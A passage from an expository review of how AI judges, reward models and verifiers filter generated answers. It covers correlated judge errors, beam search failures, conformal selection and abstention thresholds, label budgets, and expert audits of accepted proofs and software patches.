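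| Wrong answers | F, one call | F, nine calls | Precision, one call | Precision, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fools 40% of judges | 40% | 27% | 37% | 48% |
| Half fool 70% of judges, half fool 10% | 40% | 45% | 37% | 36% |

A developer who measured only the judges' average error rates could not tell these cases apart.

Iyengar found both patterns with real answers and a pool of eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine judge calls instead of one multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026. The ceiling fell on 61% of questions, but its average barely changed, and measured success moved by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls multiplied false acceptances by 0.75 and true acceptances by 1.07. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

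Voting over repeated calls to a single model can also help or hurt. Zhao and colleagues built a test from answers that their own system had found hard to judge. GPT-4o accepted 76.5% of the correct answers and 69% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 22.5% of the wrong answers with one call, but only 17.5% with a vote of five. o1-preview, which was right more often than not, improved from 68.8% to 79.4% with the vote.

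### How many independent votes a panel contains

Judges built on models from different companies should make less similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people.

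The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation ρ could not raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

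The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority was correct on about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Smarter ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulation, even with access to the gold labels. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shared error on the main set.

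These results are consistent with Weaver's success. Weaver's verifiers varied widely in quality, so weighting them could correct for large differences. Even there, each additional verifier helped less as errors overlapped. Kohli's judges were about equally accurate, so the remaining problem was mainly their shared errors.

### Mistakes that many judges make

When judges make errors, they mostly accept wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), such acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges. The share depends partly on how many wrong answers a test contains, and some verifiers are more prone to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

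Judges can accept an answer because of superficial features alone. According to the same review, when tested with single symbols or stock phrases that usually open a line of reasoning, Llama-3-70B had an average false positive rate of about 81% and Qwen2.5-72B 67%, compared with only 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. Reward models can also still favour long answers, as they did in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 experiments.

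Plausible but faulty reasoning can be hard to catch. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that one widely used 7-billion-parameter model accepts 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones. They attribute this partly to its training data. In one common dataset, 73% of steps are correct although only 14% of solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. Training on pairs of right and wrong next steps reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1% and improved best-of-N accuracy by up to 33%.

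Judges also overrate models related to them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Shared errors can therefore cause this bias even without a preference for familiar styles, with a model judging its own answers as the extreme case.

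Selection concentrates all these errors. Suppose that 10% of wrong answers are persuasive, and that a judge accepts 90% of those but only 5% of other wrong answers. After one judge, persuasive answers make up 67% of the wrong answers that pass. If three judges must all accept, and their errors are independent within each group, the overall false positive rate falls from 13.5% to 7.3%, but persuasive answers make up 99.8% of the wrong answers that pass. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring unanimity still raised the share of accepted proofs that were valid, while a majority rule accepted more of the valid proofs.

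### Discarding partial solutions

Some systems use a verifier before an answer is complete. In *beam search*, the generator writes several possible next steps, the verifier keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the generator continues from those. This saves computing time if the verifier is right. If it discards every partial solution that could have led to a correct answer, the search can no longer find one. If each stage keeps a usable partial solution 95% of the time, about 60% of searches still have one after ten stages.

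In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain resampling on two 7-billion-parameter generators, measuring coverage among the solutions each method returned. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method returned one solution, but trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, with a verifier that predicts whether a partial solution will end correctly, resampling overtook search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it used more computation, generating eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

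The team traced 77% to 89% of failed searches to stages where the verifier discarded every usable partial solution. The losses were largest on hard problems and on problems harder than any in the verifier's training data, which is where search should help most. Choosing partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, raised the rate of keeping a usable one by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points.

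Only an exact final check, such as a proof checker, would turn the full lead in coverage into an equal lead in accuracy. The team did not test larger verifiers, which might discard fewer good paths.

### Frontier models as judges

The strongest models of 2026 are much better judges than those in most earlier experiments. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 200 solutions to hard competition problems in which people had marked the wrong steps. Its measure, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps a judge flags with the share of correct steps it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5, while the best process reward models in earlier tests scored between 35 and 60. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

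Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, outperformed Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points after discussing their findings, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. This claim does not cover GPT-5.4. The copies come from one model, so differences between models cannot explain the gain. Each copy listed the errors it had found, and an error that one copy raised and no other disputed counted as agreed. Pooling findings this way keeps errors that one copy found and the others missed by chance, which a majority vote would discard.

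Errors that judges make consistently are harder to remove. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with known preferences.

| Panel | Average judge, general pairs | Error correlation | Majority vote, general pairs | Majority vote, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
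| GPT-5.6-sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

If the three frontier judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time on the general pairs, but they amounted to only 1.4 independent votes. On the safety pairs, their majority vote was slightly less accurate than their 71% average. The six frontier judges in the last row are these three and three Gemini models. Adding the five weaker open models to those six made the panel's errors less alike and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general pairs and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. On the general pairs, though, GPT-5.6-sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own.

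A judge with high average accuracy can also make most of its errors on one kind of item. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was 96.2% accurate overall but 57.1% accurate on the items classed as ambiguous. It made 60 of its 68 errors on those items, and 53 of the 60 were too lenient. If a generator produced many borderline answers, the judge would therefore be a much weaker filter than its overall accuracy suggests.

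More reasoning helps strong judges only a little. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer and found that written reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest judge and 0.4 for the strongest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models, even at high reasoning effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized judging model. Disagreement among the human raters may account for some of these errors.

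Sometimes the judge lacks the evidence it needs. On one set of computer tasks in *OSReward*, 88% of errors across eight judges were false acceptances. The false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% once a task ran past 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots and could not confirm that the agent had completed the earlier steps.

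## 2024 to 2026: setting the threshold from a small set of gold labels

A judge's published accuracy is measured on other people's questions and generators. To learn how often a filter errs on their own outputs, developers need gold labels for some of those outputs, and expert labelers are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, and ten minutes per answer, 100 labels would cost more than $8,000. Developers therefore want to know how much they can learn from a few hundred labels and how to use them to choose a threshold.

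### Measuring both error rates

The developer takes the generator they plan to deploy, runs it on the tasks it will face, and applies the intended threshold. They then label a random sample of the accepted outputs and another of the rejected ones. The accepted sample gives precision directly, and the two samples together give the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F.

The usual example filter accepts 260 of 1,000 outputs. If 69 of 100 labelled accepted outputs are correct, and 3 of 100 labelled rejected outputs are correct, then across all 1,000 the filter accepts about 179 correct outputs and rejects about 22, so T is about 89%. It also accepts about 81 of the 798 wrong outputs, so F is about 10%.

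The estimate of T is very uncertain because it depends on only 3 correct outputs in the rejected sample. The 95% interval for the share of rejected outputs that are correct runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, which gives a range for T of about 74% to 97%, even if the precision estimate is exactly right. A developer who only wants to know precision does not need the rejected sample.

Labels are most useful near the thresholds a developer is considering. If the developer raises the threshold, only labels on outputs that score above the new one still count towards precision. For the invented scorer B, about 42 of 100 labelled outputs accepted at the moderate threshold would still be accepted at the strict one.

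The sample must also come from the current generator, since both error rates change when the generator changes. Iyengar tried to forecast how many software issues a pool of 175 agent systems would collectively solve. When the labelled results came from the 16 oldest systems, every method's forecast was far too low, because later systems were much stronger.

### Agreement rates and benchmark ranks

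Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with gold labels. Suppose that 95% of a generator's outputs are correct, and that a judge accepts 95% of outputs at random. The judge agrees with the gold labels 90.5% of the time, and its acceptance rate matches the generator's accuracy. But its T and F are equal, so the outputs it accepts are no more accurate on average than the ones it rejects. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with equal T and F can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

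They also show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's accuracy by 15 points and understate another's by the same amount. Agreement would have to exceed 99% for every model to guarantee the right order for models that differ by a few points. In one test, Llama-3-70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Although Llama-3-70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, its grades put the models in the wrong order.

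Pooling outputs from different tasks also inflates a judge's measured performance. Iyengar's patch judge had an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 across all SWE-Bench Verified issues but 0.75 within an issue. The pooled figure was higher partly because the judge could tell easy issues from hard ones. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it.

Pooled error rates can mislead a forecast much more. Nine judge calls on GPQA produced a gain of 4.8 points. The forecast was 10.0 points with pooled rates and 4.6 when each question's candidates and verdicts were kept together. Pooling hides the fact that the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes both error rates in its accuracy estimates and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

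Public benchmarks for reward models can be even worse guides. Most of them test whether a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, checked whether such scores predict what happens when the reward model is used to select answers. They ran best-of-N with 14 reward models and up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. For each model, they measured overoptimization as a single number, based on how far its results departed from the true reward as N grew. They then tried 16 benchmark designs. The table shows how much of the variation in overoptimization four of these designs explained (r²), for two generators.

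| Benchmark design | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution against one wrong answer from an early GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Three stylings of a correct GPT-4o answer against three of a wrong one, as in RM-Bench | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o against one wrong answer from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three correct answers against three wrong ones, all from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

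The first design fails partly because the two kinds of answer differ in length and detail. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while the early GPT-4 wrote at length, so a reward model could score well by rating shorter answers higher. The better designs compare answers that differ mainly in correctness and come from many models.

These correlations come from only 14 reward models. They would probably be lower on other tasks, because the benchmarks used the same mathematics problems as the best-of-N runs. The benchmark designs that tracked overoptimization most closely were not the best predictors of results after reinforcement learning. A good benchmark can help a developer shortlist reward models, but it can't supply the error rates at a particular threshold.

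### What 100 labels can establish

Suppose a developer labels 100 accepted outputs, drawn at random from different questions. The number of wrong outputs follows a binomial distribution, which gives these intervals for precision.

| Wrong outputs among 100 | Estimated precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 2 | 98% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 31 | 69% | 59% to 78% |

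With ten errors, the true share of wrong outputs could be anywhere from 5% to 17%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many labels.

A developer who wants to promise a limit on the error rate needs a margin between that limit and the rate measured on the gold labels. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses the exact binomial bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with a chosen probability, such as 10%. At that probability, 10 errors in 100 labels give a bound of 15%. To claim an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, the developer can have at most 5 errors in 100 labels, or about 40 in 500.

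Labels on several answers to the same question carry less information than labels on answers to different questions. If the 100 labels cover ten answers to each of ten questions, and correctness has a correlation of 0.3 within questions, the formula for a panel's effective votes gives 100/(1 + 9 × 0.3), equivalent to about 27 independent labels. Labeling one answer to each of 100 questions is usually better.

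### Conformal selection

A more ambitious aim is to choose the cut-off itself so that the accepted outputs meet a target. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, do this by comparing each new output with labelled ones, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. The developer picks a limit α for the expected false discovery rate, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect outputs with gold labels, and train a small model on some of them to predict whether an output is correct. Its prediction is the surrogate score.
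2. Keep the remaining labelled outputs as a *calibration set*, which plays no part in the training.
3. For each new output, count the wrong calibration outputs that score at least as high. Its *p-value* is one plus this count, divided by one plus the size of the calibration set.
4. Sort the p-values of the m new outputs from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accept the first k outputs. Statisticians call this rule the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

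The example below has 199 calibration outputs and ten new ones, and α is 20%, so the limit for the k-th output is 0.02k. The table omits the last four outputs, which have p-values above 0.2.

| New output, by score | Wrong calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2nd | 2 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 5 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| 4th | 11 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
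| 5th | 23 | 0.120 | 0.10 |
| 6th | 27 | 0.140 | 0.12 |

The procedure accepts the first four outputs. The p-value of the fourth means that roughly 6% of all outputs are both wrong and score at least as high. The expected number of these among ten new outputs is 0.6, or 15% of the four accepted. Accepting a fifth would raise the estimate to 1.2 wrong outputs in five, or 24%, which is above the limit.

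Gui and colleagues prove that the expected false discovery rate stays at or below α for any generator and any scorer, however few labels there are. With a poor scorer, the method accepts fewer outputs.

The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that swapping a new output with a calibration output does not change the probability of the data. This holds when both are drawn independently from the same prompts and generator. It fails if the new outputs come from a different generator or harder prompts. It also fails if the new outputs are best-of-N winners and the calibration set holds ordinary outputs, so a developer who selects the best of 16 should calibrate on winners from pools of 16. The guarantee covers only a single pass over a batch, so it does not apply to repeated draws on the rejected prompts, which are mostly the hard ones.

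Even when exchangeability holds, the limit applies to an average, not to each output. With a false discovery rate of 10%, 80 of 100 accepted outputs might each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 20 a 46% chance. All the accepted outputs on one medical topic could be wrong.

The guarantee is weakest when few outputs qualify, because a batch with no acceptances counts as having no errors. Suppose the procedure accepts nothing in 95% of batches from a weak generator, and accepts a single wrong output in each of the other 5%. The false discovery rate is then 5%, even though every accepted output is wrong.

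With a small calibration set, the rule must also accept either many outputs or none, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the set. Gui and colleagues' smallest experiment had 100 labels, 30 of them for calibration, and 500 new outputs. At α = 5%, the rule can then accept either at least 323 of the 500 or none. With 2,000 labels, 600 of them for calibration, the minimum falls from 323 to 17.

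On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, at a limit of 5%, the method accepted up to half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. A simpler rule accepted an answer when the model's own stated probability of being right was at least 1 − α. This rule exceeded the limit and found fewer of the correct answers. The most informative inputs to the trained score measured the similarity among 20 answers to the same question.

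A few hundred labels were enough for useful results, and 500 were enough for chest X-ray reports. But programs assigned these labels, and the guarantee covers only what the labels measure. A trivia answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. An X-ray report counted as correct if a program found that at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's, and that program does not always agree with human graders.

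### Letting the judge abstain

Jung and colleagues apply a threshold to a judge's confidence in its verdict. A cheap judge first compares two answers. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge compares them. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the system returns no verdict.

Judges tend to be overconfident. On pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, and its confidence differed from its agreement rate by about 22 points on average. Jung and colleagues prompted it five times, each time with example choices from a different annotator, and averaged the five probabilities. This reduced the average difference to 9.5 points. When the examples had random labels, the difference was 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on this dataset seems to come from averaging several differently prompted verdicts, and little from imitating particular people.

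The procedure starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates a binomial bound on disagreement among the labelled pairs that remain, and it stops before the bound exceeds the target. The fixed order keeps the repeated tests from raising the risk of a false guarantee. For a 10% limit on disagreement with 90% confidence, a threshold needs at least 22 labelled pairs above it to pass, even if the judge gets all of them right.

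The table gives results over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labelled pairs in each. The targets were 90% agreement on Reddit summaries and 85% on conversations from Chatbot Arena.

| Method | Summaries: pairs judged | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chat: pairs judged | Chat: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
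| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labels | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges in sequence, binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third row uses the labels in the obvious way, by choosing a threshold that only just meets the target on them. Such a threshold misses the target on new pairs about half the time. The binomial bound adds the missing margin. In the last row, cheaper judges also handled most of the pairs.

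Gui and colleagues guarantee that errors stay below the limit on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Jung and colleagues instead guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the threshold from the set actually drawn meets the target. A developer who calibrates once and then deploys will usually prefer the second guarantee. The developer can also apply a fixed threshold to outputs as they arrive, while the conformal rule needs the whole batch.

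The method still met its target in over 90% of runs when the calibration and test answers came from different chatbots. This was a mild change, however, because all the conversations came from the same dataset.

Abstention leaves the difficult cases unresolved. Human annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on pairs that the system judged and 82% of the time on pairs that it skipped. In selection, the skipped pairs would often be two good candidates of similar quality. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt warn that abstention can also bias a comparison of models if it happens more often for good models than for bad ones.

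### How many labels a judge can save

A second judge can help estimate precision when there are few expert labels. Suppose it passes 93% of 5,000 accepted outputs. Experts label 100 of those outputs and pass 90, while the judge passes 95 of the same 100. The judge is about 5 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate of precision is 88%. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

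The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels on the outputs in question. With unlimited verdicts and the best weighting of the correction, each label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, which is 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the outputs are correct. The saving is then at most a factor of two, however many verdicts the judge gives.

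This seriously limits a developer who wants to check a good filter. The filter's own verdict doesn't help, because it is "accept" for every accepted output and so has no correlation with the experts' labels. If the filter's precision is 90%, a second judge must agree with the experts on more than 90% of the accepted outputs before it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A judge that passes 95% of the correct outputs and catches half of the wrong ones agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, just above that minimum. But its correlation with their labels is only 0.46, so 100 expert labels combined with this judge are about as informative as 127 expert labels alone.

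A judge can reduce the need for gold labels further when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model under evaluation, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four, rather than two. Having the judge give probabilities also helps a little. In tests on MMLU with pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor always stayed below two. The theorem compares the judge with the model it evaluates, so stronger judges are still subject to the limit if the models they evaluate improve as fast.

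### Choosing a threshold for the number of attempts

A developer with a fixed number of attempts per task wants the threshold that yields the most solved tasks, which is not always the one with the highest precision. Iyengar compared thresholds on an AI judge's probability that a software agent's patch was correct, using 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. Accepting only patches with a probability of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%.

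With a single attempt, a filter can remove answers but not replace them. Success falls from p to pT, so the filter must have rejected about 23% of the correct patches. With more attempts, a rejection does less harm because a later patch may pass, and the higher precision of a strict threshold starts to help. The resampling formula shows this change for scorer B on a question with p = 0.2.

| Attempts | No filter | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
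|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 48% | 34% |
| 8 | 20% | 63% | 55% |
| 16 | 20% | 69% | 78% |
| 64 | 20% | 69% | 93% |

Iyengar's planner learned this pattern from labelled attempts on half of the issues, then chose thresholds for the other half. It used no filter with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. On average, its resolution rate was 0.33 points below that of the best choice in hindsight. The shortfall was 2.62 points with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 points with no filter. A version of the planner that pooled the judge's error rates across issues fell 2.36 points short because it picked too strict a threshold for 16 attempts.

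The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options correctly. On programming problems, where it chose between generators and numbers of samples, its largest forecast error across the options averaged 6 points, but its choices were only 0.6 points worse than the best option. An error that shifts every forecast equally doesn't change the ranking. For the same reason, 100 labels may be enough to choose between two thresholds even if they leave the precision of both uncertain by several points.

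However, the SWE-Bench pilot covered 246 issues, which is not small by the standards of expert labelling, and its labels came from running tests. These figures are also calculated as if a wrong patch were no worse than no patch. In the table's first row, the system returns a wrong answer 80% of the time without a filter and 8% of the time with the moderate filter. If a wrong answer does even 3% as much harm as a correct one does good, the filter is worth using with a single attempt. Redwood Research's team faced a similar choice in 2022 and set its threshold by how much loss of quality it would tolerate.

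### Ranking by score and checking the best candidates

When a reliable check exists but costs too much to run on every output, the developer can use the score only to decide what to check first. If the relation between score and correctness is known, the cheapest policy is the break-even rule from the first section. Dughmi and colleagues also designed a policy, ADAP, for the usual case where the relation is unknown. ADAP needs no labels in advance because each check supplies one.

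In each round, ADAP draws new candidates, adds them to those it has not yet checked, ranks them all by score, and checks the highest-scoring ones. It stops at the first candidate that passes and otherwise starts a larger round, so harder questions get a larger search. If a check takes ten times the resources of drawing and scoring a candidate, the first round draws 8 candidates and checks up to 6. The next three rounds draw 32, 64 and 128 candidates and check up to 12, 24 and 48.

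The policy relies on the assumption that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. The judge whose 10s were less reliable than its 9s would violate it. Dughmi and colleagues prove that, when the assumption holds, the policy's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. This factor is far too large to help with budgeting, but it does not grow with the difficulty of the question or the price of a check. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if scores could relate to correctness in any way at all, every policy could in some cases cost more than the ideal one by a factor that grows with the price of a check.

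The team tested ADAP on contest mathematics and on programming problems with hidden tests, again assuming that each check takes ten times the resources of generating a candidate.

| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average candidates drawn | 274 | 140 |
| Average checks | 155 | 61 |
| Average cost | 1,819 | 748 |
| Cost of the cheapest fixed plan that solves every problem | 4,597 | 3,788 |
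| Success of the best fixed plan at ADAP's cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |

A fixed plan uses the same number of candidates and checks for every problem, so both numbers must be large enough for the hardest one. The team chose the fixed plans in hindsight, which makes ADAP's advantage more convincing.

ADAP still checked more than half of the mathematics candidates it drew. If each check took an expert ten minutes, 155 checks for one problem would take about 26 hours, so the method suits automatic checks such as hidden tests much better than human review. The results also exclude problems with no correct answer among the recorded candidates, including 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. On a problem the generator cannot solve, the policy would keep drawing and checking indefinitely, so a deployed system also needs a limit on draws and checks.

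## 2026: what experts find in outputs that passed

Most gold labels in the experiments described so far came from programs, such as extended tests, answer keys and large reward models. In 2026, several teams had specialists grade outputs that an automatic check had already accepted. The specialists rejected many of them, sometimes for flaws that a more thorough version of the same check would have missed.

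### Proofs of open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems then listed there as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and screens them with a built-in verifier that also works in prose. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the 212 responses that passed.

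Mathematicians graded the 212 responses in two stages. A larger team, most of whom did not specialize in the relevant areas, quickly cut the pool to 27. Specialists then examined those 27 closely and consulted outside experts about novelty. The team could not clearly grade 12 of the 212, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 divided as follows.

| Grade | Responses | Share |
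|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but did not answer the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier's precision was therefore 31.5% if the gold label is technical correctness, and 6.5% if the gold label also requires answering the question Erdős meant.

Most of the 50 misdirected answers were trivial. Often the response used a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, because the team had not given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site. In other cases, the site or Erdős's own papers had left out or miscopied a condition, which made the problem too easy.

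Of the 13 good answers, nine were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of these there and rediscovered the other four. The remaining four seem to be new, though two solve only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought none would make a research paper by itself. At one point, nine solutions had seemed new. The experts spent longer searching the literature and working out what each problem meant than checking the mathematics.

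We should expect low precision on open problems because the base accuracy is so low, but the verifier was also a fairly weak filter. Nobody graded the 488 attempts that didn't pass. If we assume they were all wrong, which favors the verifier, and treat the run as one answer per problem, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 technically wrong answers, a false positive rate of 22%. Its T/F was then at most about 4.6, half that of the example filter.

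The experts' grades were also somewhat noisy. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four new ones. Four accepted it and one rejected it because an important step was described as standard but not proved, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Such disagreements could change a few grades but could hardly account for 137 flawed proofs.

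Aletheia did better on a later test with clearer questions. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or supporting theorems, from their current research. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), most expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them, and experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct. The mathematicians knew exactly what their problems meant, which probably prevented most misreadings.

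Models have since produced proofs faster than experts can read them. OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Experts have to read an average of 1/precision accepted solutions to find each valid one. In Aletheia's run, this was about 15 graded responses for each correct answer to the intended question.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to reduce the work of expert review while rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. Their system, OSVerify, first searches a solution for possible errors, both as a whole and part by part. It then checks each suspected error separately and rejects the solution if any of them is real and serious. They tested it on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately weak judge. Voting over repeated verdicts rejected 36% of invalid proofs, OSVerify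 58%, and a version of OSVerify with extra training 62%. If 2% of candidates were valid, experts would have to read about 34 accepted proofs per valid one after voting, and about 20 after the version with extra training. These figures don't account for the difficulty of choosing the threshold in advance.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and found that each contained mistakes OpenAI's internal models had missed. But a mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily invalidate its main result.

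### Software patches

Stroebl and colleagues' extended tests, like the original ones, could only check what a program does when it runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the broader standard of whether a software project's maintainers would accept the change.

Five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, each attempted 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 475 patches, 265 passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from the three projects the issues came from reviewed all 265, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

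Maintainers can also reject good work, by mistake or as a matter of taste. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

Of all the AI patches, 56% passed the tests. The share of all patches that maintainers accepted was 34.9 percentage points lower, or 24.2 points lower after the correction. Maintainers therefore accepted about 37% of the patches that passed, or just over half after the correction.

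The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be between 53% and 81%, which would put the corrected share between about 71% and 46%, respectively. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, about 47% of the passing patches would be good. In all these cases, a large share of the patches that passed would not have been merged as they stood.

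Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted about the same share of patches from Claude 4 Opus as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's patches failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. Test results alone would have shown most of the earlier improvement in whether patches worked, but little of the later improvement in code quality.

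The tests rarely rejected good patches. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found good patches for only one issue.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model submitted one patch without feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The result is still relevant to selection, because a pipeline that resamples until the tests pass also gives the model no feedback from a maintainer. Newer models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test results.

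### Reviews of research papers

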